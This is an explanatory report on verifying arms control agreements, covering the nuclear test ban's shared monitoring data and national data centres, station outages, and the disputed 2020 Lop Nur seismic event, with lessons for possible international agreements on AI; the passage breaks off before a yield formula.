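# Shared monitoring data with independent national analysis: a way to verify agreements between rival states

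## Who collects, who analyses and who judges

In arms control, verification means checking whether the parties to an agreement do what they promised. States have checked one another's nuclear tests, missiles and nuclear material for more than fifty years, often despite deep mistrust, and have divided the work in different ways. Under some agreements, every member receives the monitoring data and draws its own conclusions. Under others, an international inspectorate examines the evidence and reports to the members. For the most secret objects, engineers have designed devices that take a measurement and show only whether the object passes or fails.

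Researchers and some governments now discuss agreements on artificial intelligence, which raise the same choice of who analyses and judges the evidence, with an AI system as a new candidate. Rival states could jointly operate a single system, a joint AI verifier, to examine the evidence and report its finding to all of them. Or they could give each government the evidence, along with any results that a shared system had computed from it, and let national experts repeat the analysis with tools they choose. The choice is harder for AI than for nuclear tests because the material to be checked is among the most secret that states and companies hold.

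### From a measurement to an accusation

Verifying an agreement, such as a ban on underground nuclear tests, takes five steps: collecting, authenticating, processing and interpreting data, then judging compliance. A regime can assign each step to a different body.

Collection starts with a seismometer, an instrument that records ground motion. Its recording, the seismogram, is raw data, or data that no one has yet selected or interpreted.

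Whoever receives the seismogram then needs to know that nobody altered it on the way. Checking this is called authentication, and it is usually done with a digital signature. Equipment at the station uses the recording and a secret key to compute a short code, and anyone with the matching public key can check the code against the recording. If even one number in the recording has changed, the check fails. But a signature can't reveal whether the host state tampered with the seismometer itself, because the station will sign a false recording like any other.

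Processing turns raw data into a product, which is anything an analyst or a program makes from the measurements. An earthquake or explosion sends out fast pressure waves and slower shear waves, and the lag between their arrivals grows with distance. If the pressure waves travel at 6 kilometres per second and the shear waves at 3.5, which are reasonable figures for the Earth's crust, each second of lag corresponds to about 8.4 kilometres. A lag of ten seconds therefore puts the source about 84 kilometres from the station. Circles drawn around three stations, with these distances as radii, cross near one point. By repeating this for every disturbance, a program produces a list of located events, with times and magnitudes. The program also discards weak signals and groups arrivals into events, and someone who has only the list cannot recover an event that the program dropped.

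An analyst interprets the list by working out whether each event was, for example, an explosion, an earthquake or a collapsing mine, though the data may not settle it. The analyst's answer is still a product, whereas a verdict is the conclusion that a state has or has not kept the agreement, such as "This government tested a nuclear weapon in March". Seismology alone cannot supply a verdict, because somebody has to decide what the treaty's wording covers, how far to believe the accused state's explanation, and how sure to be before accusing anyone. Two governments can disagree on these questions even if they agree on every seismogram.

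Treaty drafters can decide in advance how some conduct will be judged. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a survey of methods and a working paper from the research organisation RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out that states can treat a refusal to cooperate with inspection as presumptive evidence of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. They add that the parties could define the refusal itself as a breach.

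### Three ways to divide the work

In a regime of shared data with national re-analysis, members agree on a set of sensors and all receive the raw data. A common centre may also publish analyses, but each state's experts can redo them. The nuclear test ban network follows this pattern through national data centres, which states designate to receive and analyse its data. Members have to trust the sensors and the signatures. The monitored state has to accept that its rivals will keep the data and may study them for purposes unrelated to the treaty.

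The staff of a common inspectorate do most of the work, from visiting sites and taking measurements to analysing them and reporting the findings. Members see the findings more often than the underlying measurements. This arrangement requires members to trust the staff to be competent and impartial, and the monitored state to trust them to be discreet.

The remaining design puts the analysis inside a single trusted device that releases only an answer. Information barriers, which engineers developed for inspecting nuclear warheads, work this way. A joint AI verifier would be a much more ambitious use of the principle, since an AI system could weigh many kinds of evidence, while a warhead instrument applies one fixed test. The host has to trust that the device reveals nothing except the answer, and the other side has to trust that the host has not rigged the device. If the parties later dispute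 the answer, they may have no data to re-examine.

| Step | Shared data, national re-analysis | Common inspectorate | Trusted device or joint AI verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Agreed sensors | Inspectors and their instruments | Sensors feeding the device |
| Authenticating | Every member checks the signatures | Inspectors check seals and records | Both sides vet the equipment; the device checks its inputs |
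| Processing | A common centre, each state, or both | Inspectorate | Device |
| Interpreting | Each state | Inspectorate | Device, within limits the parties set |
| Judging | Each state | Member states, using the inspectorate's report | Member states, using the device's answer |

In the bottom row, states make the final decision under every design. A joint verifier could report that a training run exceeded a limit, but governments would still have to decide whether to believe the report and how to respond.

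Existing regimes don't fit the table neatly. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews three kinds of nuclear agreement. Under the non-proliferation treaties, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where, and international inspectors check the declarations on site. To find secret facilities, the inspectors rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies, so they don't collect all the information themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, had no common analyst for their missile treaties. Each side watched the other by satellite, and under the stricter treaties they also exchanged declarations and inspected each other's sites. Test bans rely on sensors, including an international network that Baker puts at 300 stations, and on analysts who infer where a signal came from.

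Baker found no known major failure in the strongest widely used system from each of the three families. This evidence is thin, because it includes at most a few known attempts at serious violations and would not include a violation that nobody noticed. Still, it gives no reason to think that only one division of labour can work.

National re-analysis can correct a bad reading of the evidence and may reveal that something is missing, but it cannot make up for data that nobody collected. Early international nuclear safeguards concentrated on the facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon despite inspections, mainly because the inspectors were measuring at the wrong places. Sending their measurements to every national laboratory would have done little good.

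### What states might want to check about AI

Baker and colleagues limit their survey to large-scale computing, meaning thousands of specialised AI chips running for several months. States could set very different rules at that scale, such as a cap on the number of operations used to train a model, or a requirement that developers test whether a new model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain. If those tests showed an unmanageable risk, developers would have to hold back large-scale release until further tests showed that they had dealt with it.

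Baker and colleagues argue that states checking such rules would need to confirm that a developer's declared computing produced its models and outputs as claimed, and that the test results are genuine. States would also need to rule out undeclared computing, both in known data centres, where the declared work should account for all use of the chips, and in hidden ones. Even if all these checks succeeded, inspectors could not tell whether a model below the cap is safe, which the survey treats as a separate problem.

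Much of the verification work is the same whatever the rule. Somebody must establish which models, data and code ran on the chips before anyone can test them. Developers guard these most closely. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without paying to train it. The training data and code help a rival build its next model.

The comparison with seismology fails if the monitoring data includes an AI model's weights. A seismogram of a nuclear test may reveal something about the size of the explosion, but nobody can build the bomb from it. A developer who shared the weights would be handing over the product itself. Some records, such as power meter readings from a data centre, reveal much less, and whether shared monitoring can work for AI depends a good deal on how much states can verify from them.

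Baker is fairly optimistic that concerns about secrecy can be overcome, provided engineers first develop secure, privacy-protecting ways to inspect chips. Users of AI chips may fear that inspection would expose their data and software to spies and saboteurs, and even the location of a data centre can be sensitive. But nearly all states agreed to disclose where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. Baker expects states to accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least while AI security remains a lower priority.

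The later RAND survey leans towards confidential analysis on equipment that both sides have vetted. Its technical options include security features built into the chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors that record physical signals such as power use. Small computing clusters, physically secured by both sides, could then examine the evidence. The survey also counts national intelligence among its six layers of verification, and this is the layer in which each state most clearly works alone. Baker and colleagues list as a drawback that third parties would find such work harder to verify. Governments can seldom show the proof that their intelligence agencies claim to have.

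Even with joint equipment, verification without restraint could expose secrets and centralise information and power, according to the 2025 survey. One of its proposed safeguards is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Many of the technologies had not been built or seriously tested when the survey appeared.

### AI diplomacy in late 2026

Governments issued several declarations on AI safety in the autumn of 2026. None of the main texts provides for states to receive monitoring data about one another.

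In September the leaders of twenty countries and the president of the European Commission signed a joint appeal, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They asked the members of the United Nations to consider an international body that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states when AI systems cross thresholds of capability. The signatories did not say who would hold the evidence or who would analyse it.

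The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments and ten companies as signers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, with Britain and Japan among the additions. The Canadian copy calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management. The Dutch copy adds verification to that list, with no explanation of what it would involve.

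Signers of the Paris Call agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing methods and stress test results. They also recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious incidents, including between governments. Most of this is finished analysis. A foreign government could compare the published results but would have no right to the records behind them, and the declaration does not settle who decides which findings are sensitive. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, thinks the Call as a whole lacks teeth.

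At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The proposed framework includes common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and praised the UN's scientific panel on AI for giving all countries the same evidence, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. However, the panel assesses the opportunities and risks of AI in general and does not monitor whether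 a particular state keeps a promise.

Unequal expertise would limit how much many governments could learn from shared data. allAfrica reports that when the UN opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July, 111 of the countries present were joining a discussion of AI for the first time. A state with no specialists and few chips could receive a full set of monitoring data and still have to trust someone else's interpretation of it.

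On 30 November, Andy Burnham, Britain's prime minister, proposed that the G20 group of large economies agree a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out the compact's four guardrails. Humans should be able to notice when AI goes wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks, and AI should be kept from bad actors. Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

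The British plan, like the UN proposal and the Paris Call, mainly concerns checks on companies by independent evaluators or national authorities. Such checks could produce evidence for later use in an agreement between states, but a rival government has little reason to accept an evaluator that it did not choose and whose data it cannot see. The states with the most to verify are also largely absent. Neither the United States nor China is among the signers named in the Finnish, Canadian or Dutch texts, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain's effort needs the support of both.

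## The nuclear test ban network and its national data centres

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. Its monitoring network is the main working example of states sharing data and each re-analysing it independently. A common centre in Vienna sends members the measurements and its own results, and each government judges for itself whether a nuclear explosion took place.

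The treaty has not entered into force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Until it does, the network is run by a preparatory commission known by the initials of the organisation it will become, CTBTO. By the end of 2025, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 187 states had signed the treaty and 178 had ratified it. The CTBTO had certified that 293 of the 321 planned stations met its technical requirements. Of the planned stations, 170 record ground motion. The others detect sound in the oceans or infrasound, which is too low for people to hear, or sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. On an average day in 2025 the network carried 36 gigabytes of data and products.

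### From the station to the government

If somebody sets off an explosion underground, the seismic waves reach a primary seismic station within minutes. It is one of 50 meant to record and transmit continuously. A typical station measures ground motion in three directions at least 40 times a second and groups the measurements into frames that each cover up to ten seconds. At the minimum rate, a ten-second frame holds 1,200 measurements.

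Each station signs its data before sending them. Coyne, Bobrov and colleagues (2012), in *CTBTO*, describe two data formats. In the newer one, the equipment signs the recording from each direction separately and can then sign the frame as a whole. It also numbers the frames in sequence. The secret key sits in tamper-resistant hardware, which reports any attempt to interfere with it. Stations also send information about their own condition, such as whether the clock is accurate and whether someone has opened the instrument vault.

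The frame travels by satellite or land line to the International Data Centre in Vienna, directly or through a national data centre in the host country. At least 97 per cent of the data should arrive within five minutes of recording.

Programs in Vienna process the recordings in ten-minute blocks. They discard faulty channels, filter out noise and search for signals that stand out from the background. For each signal they measure the arrival time, the strength and the direction it came from. Other programs then work out which arrivals at different stations belong to the same event. The first automatic list comes out about an hour after an event, and fuller lists follow at four and six hours, according to CTBTO's *International Data Centre*. The first list helps the centre decide which of the 120 auxiliary seismic stations to ask for recordings, since these stations send data only on request.

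Analysts then correct the programs' mistakes, refine the locations and add events that the programs missed. The result is the Reviewed Event Bulletin. The CTBTO now says the bulletin appears within two days of an event. In 2012, Coyne and colleagues gave a target of ten days, to be cut to 48 hours once the treaty was in force.

Seismic and acoustic recordings can show that something exploded, but not reliably that the explosion was nuclear. Radioactive particles or gases can confirm that it was, if any escape. They may take days or weeks to drift to a station, and after the station collects a sample, analysts need about three more days to produce a reviewed report. The sample doesn't show where the material came from, so analysts use weather data to trace its possible paths backwards.

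Most of the events the network detects have nothing to do with nuclear explosions. The centre reports around 100 events a day, according to *Putting the CTBT into practice* (Coxhead and Jepsen, 2009), and screens out those that look natural or otherwise non-nuclear. Its most effective test in 2012 compared two magnitudes, one based on waves that pass through the Earth's interior and the other on waves that travel along its surface. If an earthquake and an explosion have the same magnitude by the first measure, the explosion will have the smaller magnitude by the second. The centre also uses depth as a criterion. The screened bulletin gives each event a score for how far it meets the criteria, which experts chose so that a nuclear explosion would be very unlikely to be screened out. An event that stays on the list isn't necessarily suspicious, because it may have been too small or too poorly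 recorded for the centre to rule anything out.

Members can receive all of this, from the signed recordings to the screened bulletin. The treaty's Protocol (CTBTO, 2023) gives them "open, equal, timely and convenient access" to all the network's data, raw or processed. A state can have the centre automatically apply the state's own screening criteria to the standard products, free of charge. It can also supply its own software for the centre to install and run on the data.

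A government that lacks experts can ask the centre to help it identify the source of an event, and can add its own data to the request. The Protocol treats the result as that government's product, but every other member can see it. A government that wants to keep its analysis private has to do the analysis itself.

### From telexed numbers to full recordings

People have argued about who could see the seismic recordings almost since underground testing began. In 1957 the United States carried out Rainier, the first underground nuclear test to keep all its radioactive products below ground. The US Atomic Energy Commission announced that seismic signals from the test had reached no further than 400 kilometres. After scientists protested, the commission raised the figure to 3,700 kilometres, based on a recording from Alaska. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), even that figure was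 doubtful, because the same day's recording contained numerous other signals of similar size.

Experts from East and West met in Geneva the next year to work out whether they could monitor a test ban. Britain proposed a system of 160 to 170 land-based control posts, which was never built. It would have identified 90 per cent of earthquakes equivalent to five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have visited the rest, which the Soviet Union estimated at about 20 events a year and the United States at 100.

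In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a standing Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War, to design an international exchange of seismic data. The group divided the data into two levels. Level I data were measurements that station staff took from a recording, such as a wave's arrival time, strength and main frequency. Level II data were mainly the recordings themselves, called waveforms. Stations would routinely report Level I data for everything they detected, and send Level II data only on request, for events of particular interest.

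In the first trials, in 1978, analysts read arrival times and amplitudes off paper seismograms by eye, and national centres sent these values by telex over the network that weather services used. Console gives the speed of the telex as 80 bits per second, which was enough for a day's values but too slow for continuous recordings from dozens of stations.

Level I data are derived from the raw recordings. A foreign seismologist who has the arrival times from several stations can recalculate the location, and may notice that one station's time is inconsistent with the others, but needs the recording to find out why. At the wave speeds used earlier, misreading the lag between the two waves by two seconds puts the source about 17 kilometres too near or too far.

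The group's first global test, in 1984, still relied on Level I data. Two years later the Soviet Union proposed exchanging Level II data. According to a United Nations record of its work, the group agreed in 1987 to a large experiment with both kinds. It ran the experiment in 1991 over faster links that carried about 3 megabytes a day. Today's traffic is more than 10,000 times as large, although it also includes data from other kinds of sensor and the centre's own products.

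Up to four experimental data centres, in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the data from these two tests, so each superpower had one on its own soil. The third test, which began in 1995, used a prototype of a single central data centre. A single centre is cheaper to run and gives everybody the same bulletin, but no other centre of equal standing does the same analysis, so any check on the centre in Vienna now has to come from the national data centres.

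### Why states kept the final judgement

During the treaty negotiations, from 1994 to 1996, Sweden, Egypt and Brazil wanted to give all verification work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities and makes its own technical assessments. The United States and China were strongly opposed, as ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) recounts, and the negotiators settled on a separate organisation. They argued hard over which countries would sit on its 51-member Executive Council, but there was little controversy over the powers of its technical staff.

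The centre can publish an event's location, depth and magnitude and how well it fits the screening criteria, but it can't declare that the event was a nuclear test. Under paragraph 18 of Part I of the Protocol, the centre's products are "without prejudice to final judgements with regard to the nature of any event", and those judgements remain the responsibility of the member states.

Coxhead and Jepsen, who both worked on the test ban for the Australian government, stress that this leaves states with technical work to do as well as a political decision to make. International staff at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation assess the evidence and report to members on compliance, but under the test ban, national data centres have to do much of that analysis. They call this both a problem and an opportunity, because states must pay for the expertise but can organise it as they like.

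Governments probably accepted this partly because the scientific experts had spent twenty years building an exchange between national institutes, several of which already ran capable networks. The treaty also lets states use evidence from outside the common system, including satellite images and data from national seismic stations. A government might well use secret intelligence to reach a judgement but be unwilling to show it to an international secretariat. An official finding from Vienna, based only on the common data, could then have contradicted that government's own judgement.

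Once the treaty is in force, a government that suspects a test can ask for an on-site inspection, but at least 30 of the council's 51 members have to approve it. Coxhead and Jepsen expect the shared data to help a government win that approval. Several stations, usually in different countries, would have recorded the event, so members could argue about what it was but hardly about whether it happened. A request based mainly on one country's intelligence would be easier to dismiss as a political move. This expectation is reasonable but untested, since inspections can't begin until the treaty takes effect.

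### Who can use the data

The research institute NORSAR, which is well equipped, has been Norway's national data centre since the country decided to ratify the treaty in 1999. It gave the government detailed assessments of the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998 and of all six North Korean tests. According to *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*, by Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna, these assessments contain details that the CTBTO's staff have no mandate to provide.

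Running a national data centre takes steady funding. NORSAR, Norway's centre, keeps staff on duty around the clock so that it can advise the foreign ministry promptly. Norway is a rich country whose seismologists helped to design the system, yet the ministry's funding for NORSAR fell for many years. It had only recently returned to about its 1999 level, in real terms, when Ringdal and colleagues finished their history in 2021.

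Other governments do much less, and the treaty allows them to. A national centre may just read the bulletins from Vienna, examine particular events that worry its government, or reprocess all the raw data with a system comparable to Vienna's. A state that only reads the bulletins has the same legal rights as one that reprocesses all the data, but in practice it relies on the central analysts almost as much as it would under an inspectorate.

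In 2022, about a quarter of the treaty's signatories lacked a secure account for receiving data, a national data centre, or both, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2022* (2023). That is about 46 of the 186 states that had signed by then.

The CTBTO launched a programme called National Data Centres for All that year. It supplies computers and software, mainly to the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states, and trains the people who will use them. The European Union and Monaco have helped to pay for it, according to CTBTO's *National Data Centres-for-All Initiative*. By the end of 2025, 13 states had created or reactivated accounts, 17 had set up or revived national centres, and 19 had received equipment. Somalia and Latvia were the latest to open centres. If all 17 centres were in states that lacked one in 2022, perhaps 30 signatories still lack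 one.

A new centre may not be able to challenge an analysis from Vienna. Around 560 people attended the CTBTO's 24 training courses and technical meetings for national centres and station operators in 2025, but attendance is a poor measure of skill. The organisation is still developing ways to measure how well its training works, and is studying how much the new centres use the data.

The joint annual preparedness tests that Coxhead and Jepsen describe are a better test. National centres carry out their own analyses and then compare the results at a shared forum. The comparison can show which centres would miss or misread an event, and it gives their staff practice in settling differences before a real accusation arises. Coxhead and Jepsen want this cooperation to become routine for ambiguous events too, so that a government's concern doesn't seem sudden.

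States also test the centre in Vienna. The CTBTO ran a large trial of its operations in 2024. Australia, Bolivia, Egypt, Italy, Mauritania and Spain each nominated one of the six outside experts who evaluated the trial. The evaluators' report went to the signatories' working group on verification in 2025.

### Shared software and independent analysis

Most national centres could not afford to write their own analysis software, so the CTBTO gives them a free package called "NDC in a box". It includes tools for receiving the data, reviewing seismic signals and analysing radioactive samples. The CTBTO's *Background Document by the Provisional Technical Secretariat* (2025) reports that recent versions make it easier to combine the network's data with recordings from local stations.

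The software package lets a small team check an event that it could otherwise only read about. But the version released in February 2025 contains the same radionuclide analysis program that the centre in Vienna uses. An error or wrong assumption in that program would affect the official report and many of the national checks at once, and a team may take the matching results as confirmation. This matters when estimating how much safety having many analysts adds.

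States also write software for the centre. The United States has donated the system it is developing for its own national data centre, and the CTBTO is using it as the base for the new seismic and acoustic system in Vienna. France's national centre has helped develop the infrasound software, and Norway's has contributed a tool for monitoring the smallest event the network could detect. A suspicious government might not want to rely on American code to judge an accusation by the United States.

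The network has some protection against faulty or untrustworthy software. Experts from 25 national data centres tested the American software's interface for analysts in a round that ended in July 2025. The CTBTO is also moving its radionuclide software towards open source, which would let outsiders read the code. Because states receive the recordings, a government that distrusts a program can write another and run it on the same data. A few countries with the skill to do this may be enough to expose a serious error, if they publish their findings and others believe them.

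In 2025 the signatories' working group also approved a machine learning program, NET-VISA, as the new starting point for the analysts' review. It uses Bayesian statistics to find the set of events that best explains the signals across the whole network. Human analysts still check the results, and authorised users in member states can see the program's own list of events as well as the reviewed bulletin. Rival states have agreed on a common automated system for the first pass while keeping the raw data they need to check it, which they could share at little risk because the recordings contain few secrets.

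### When a station falls silent

Countries that host the stations usually run them, with help from the CTBTO. The monitored state therefore has physical access to some of the equipment that monitors it, and can stop the data by cutting a cable or switching off the power.

Stations also stop sending data for ordinary reasons, which according to the CTBTO include faulty equipment, power cuts and rodents that eat cables. In 2024 the certified primary seismic stations supplied 87.8 per cent of the data they should have, below the 98 per cent that the specifications require. The missing data was equivalent to a full year's output from five or six of the 45 certified stations. In 2025 the CTBTO made urgent purchases for stations that had failed or were at risk of failing, in countries including Canada, China, Japan, New Zealand and Russia.

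A more suspicious gap in the data followed an accident in Russia. On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval missile range near Nyonoksa, on the White Sea, killed several people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russian radionuclide stations at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data to Vienna on 10 August, and those at Bilibino and Zalesovo stopped on 13 August. The station operators reported communication and network problems. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that the accident was no concern of the CTBTO and that sending the data was voluntary. Later that month the CTBTO's head announced that the Bilibino and Zalesovo stations were working again and sending the data they had stored.

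The four stations are unlikely to have failed separately by chance. In 2024 stations of this type were missing about 4.5 per cent of their data, so if each failed independently, the chance of four particular stations all being out at a given moment would be about four in a million. But stations in one country don't fail independently. A host may gather the data from several stations at one point before sending them on, so a single fault or a single order could stop them all. The timing made an order look likely but didn't prove it.

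Even if Russia withheld the data deliberately, that would not have shown that it had broken the test ban, because a state that complies with the treaty can also have reasons to withhold data. American officials later said that the explosion happened while Russia was recovering a nuclear-powered missile. Foreign experts might have learned something about the missile's reactor from radioactive traces in the air, and Russia could have wanted to prevent that.

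The United States has made a similar complaint about China. The State Department's public report for 2020 mentioned China's practice of blocking the CTBTO's access to Chinese seismic sensors and referred readers with clearance to secret intelligence reports, according to the Polish Institute of International Affairs paper *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026). Governments without that clearance can't check the evidence of intent. A CTBTO spokeswoman told the *Wall Street Journal* in April 2020 that data from China's five stations had stopped in 2018 but had flowed without interruption since the end of August 2019. If so, the stations were transmitting again well before June 2020, when American officials say China carried out a secret test.

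Digital signatures only partly help with missing data. The newer format numbers its frames, so a receiver who has frames 5,000 and 5,040 but none in between knows that 39 are missing. If the station lost power and made no frames, the gap will appear in the recorded times. Seismic and acoustic stations must be able to store at least seven days of data, at the site or at a national data centre. After a fault in the communication link, they send the newest data first and work backwards. The signatures on the late frames show that they came from the station's signing equipment and that nobody has changed them since.

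However, a signature can't show what a missing frame contained or why it is missing, since unplugging the equipment leaves the same gap as a blown fuse. Late data call for more caution than data that arrived on time, because the host has had longer to interfere with the station. Reports of an open vault door or an attempt to access the key may reveal such interference, but they come from equipment at the same site.

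Stations in other countries offer the best protection, because seismic waves cross borders. A host that silences its own station can't stop its neighbours from recording a sizeable explosion. It can only make the event harder to locate or identify, and perhaps hide a very small one. Radioactive gas is less dependable, since the wind may carry it away from foreign stations or thin it out before it arrives. Many of the records that states might share about AI would be even harder to replace from abroad. For example, if the operator of a data centre switches off the power meter, no instrument in another country will have taken the same reading.

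The treaty's rules on missing data are fairly mild. Once it is in force, primary seismic stations will be legally required to send uninterrupted data, so Russia could no longer call this voluntary for them. The data centre must continuously monitor and report on the condition of the stations and the links, and must immediately notify those responsible when performance falls below the agreed level. But the Protocol's rules for the monitoring system don't treat a gap as evidence of a test. Baker and colleagues pointed out, for AI agreements, that states could write such a presumption into a treaty. Under that rule, test ban members would have accused many innocent hosts, because more than a tenth of the primary seismic data is missing in an ordinary year.

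## The 2020 seismic event near Lop Nur: one data set, several verdicts

Governments can also disagree even when the data arrive as intended. In February 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020 near Lop Nur, the site in western China where it tested nuclear weapons until 1996. The monitoring network had recorded faint signals that day, and members could obtain the recordings. American officials interpreted the seismic evidence as an explosion, while Norwegian seismologists and the test ban organisation said they could not tell what had happened.

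### The accusation and two statements from Vienna

The US State Department had voiced suspicions about Chinese testing since 2019. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, its under secretary for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and was preparing others with planned yields in the hundreds of tons of TNT. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), this was the first time the United States had directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. DiNanno also said that China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic waves.

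The head of the CTBTO, Robert Floyd, said the same day that the network had detected no event at that time with the characteristics of a nuclear test, and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" on 11 February and said that the United States was inventing a pretext for resuming its own tests. President Trump had announced the previous October that American testing would resume.

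Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, gave the first technical details on 17 February. A seismic station in Kazakhstan, about 720 kilometres from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75. Yeaw said there was very little possibility that it was anything but a single explosion, and that the data fitted neither an earthquake nor mining blasts, according to Ammon News' *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test*. *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that he would not say how large the explosion was or whether the United States had other intelligence.

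The CTBTO's later statements were also more specific. On the day of Yeaw's talk, it announced that its network had detected two very small seismic events at 09:18 UTC, 12 seconds apart, and published a position for each. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tons or more, and both events were far below that level. Floyd said these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence.

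In *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, Osugi (2026) finds it unclear why the organisation mentioned the two events only in its second statement. The statements are technically compatible, since a network can detect an event without analysts being able to say that it looks like a nuclear test. But many readers of the first statement must have thought that the network had recorded nothing.

The centre's reviewed bulletin would have given them the same impression. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) reports that the bulletin lists only one event in the region around Lop Nur that day, 80 minutes later. A government that relied on the bulletin would have seen nothing at 09:18, and could have found the signals only by going back to the recordings.

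Other public sources didn't help much. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They also searched earthquake databases and found no event at the site, but this is weak evidence because public catalogues often leave out events this small. They call the evidence inconclusive, since China could have used another part of the site or tested in a tunnel without leaving visible traces.

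### What one station could show

NORSAR, Norway's national data centre, published its findings on 19 February. It had independently found a small signal from the Lop Nur region at 09:18 and compared the signal's pressure waves with its shear waves.

An explosion pushes the surrounding rock outwards in all directions, which mainly produces compressional waves. In an earthquake, two blocks of rock slide past each other and produce stronger shear waves. Seismologists divide the height of the compressional waves on the seismogram by the height of the shear waves. A high ratio points towards an explosion, and NORSAR found that the compressional waves in this signal were strong compared with the shear waves.

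However, NORSAR had good data from only one station. An earthquake's compressional waves are stronger in some directions than in others, depending on the angle of the fault, and its shear waves follow a different pattern. As a result, a single station may record an ordinary earthquake that looks like an explosion. With stations on several sides, analysts can average out much of this effect. A weak signal makes an earthquake even harder to identify, because the shear waves may disappear into the background noise or the tail of the compressional waves.

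Seismologists had earlier disagreed about a tiny event in North Korea in May 2010. Some thought it might have been a nuclear explosion. Others later compared it with known explosions and earthquakes recorded on a second Chinese network, and concluded that it looked more like an earthquake.

Natural earthquakes also happen near Lop Nur. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) examines one of magnitude 4.8 close to the test site. Its waveforms resembled those of earlier earthquakes in the region more than those of China's past nuclear tests. But an earthquake of that size produces waves about 110 times as high as those from a magnitude 2.75 event, which means many more stations record it clearly.

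NORSAR concluded that it could neither confirm nor refute the American allegation. Its head of seismology and verification, Ben Dando, told Brumfiel that the wave ratios were consistent with an explosion but that the evidence was not really conclusive. Yeaw had said that he had looked at "additional data" but did not describe them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the United States had better evidence than NORSAR or was more willing to draw a conclusion from the same signal.

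### Searching the recordings again

A more sensitive method can find signals that the centre's ordinary programs miss. The usual detector compares the average strength of a recording over a short window with its average over a longer one, and reports a signal when the ratio passes a threshold, regardless of the signal's shape.

Waveform cross-correlation can detect a small seismic event by comparing new recordings with the recording of a known event nearby, called the master event. A seismologist slides the master event's recording along a new one and calculates at each step how closely the two match. Waves from neighbouring events pass through nearly the same rock, so their recordings look alike even if one event is much smaller. In computer-generated noise, the method can find a signal with only a tenth of the noise's amplitude. Detection is harder in real noise because it contains other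 seismic signals.

Kitov, who also worked on Coyne and colleagues' description of the data centre, applied this method to the network's recordings from 21 to 23 June 2020. The search used 76 master events and covered an area of roughly 780 by 750 kilometres that includes Lop Nur. It produced 30 automatic detections, 12 on each of the first two days and 6 on the third. Twenty fell between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., which suggested to Kitov that most came from open-pit mining and other industry.

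Kitov did not identify any of these detections as the alleged test. The study took the test's date from news reports, which left the hour uncertain. It does not discuss the signals at 09:18. Analysts had not reviewed the 30 detections, so some may be false.

The choice of masters also limited what the search could find. None was a Chinese nuclear explosion, because they came from bulletins issued since 2003 and China's last announced nuclear test was in 1996. At a fairly close station, a master can reveal only events within several kilometres of the master's own location. Kitov chose masters using a grid with points more than 100 kilometres apart, so the search could easily have missed an explosion between them.

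Recordings of China's old tests would make better masters for this purpose. Liang cites a 2020 report in which Anna Péczeli and Bruce Goodwin, of a research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, said such recordings might let the network detect explosions of a few tons at known test sites. But this works only for stations that recorded the old tests, and many of today's stations are newer than those tests.

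### From magnitude to yield

For an explosion in direct contact with hard rock, seismologists often estimate the yield from this relation:
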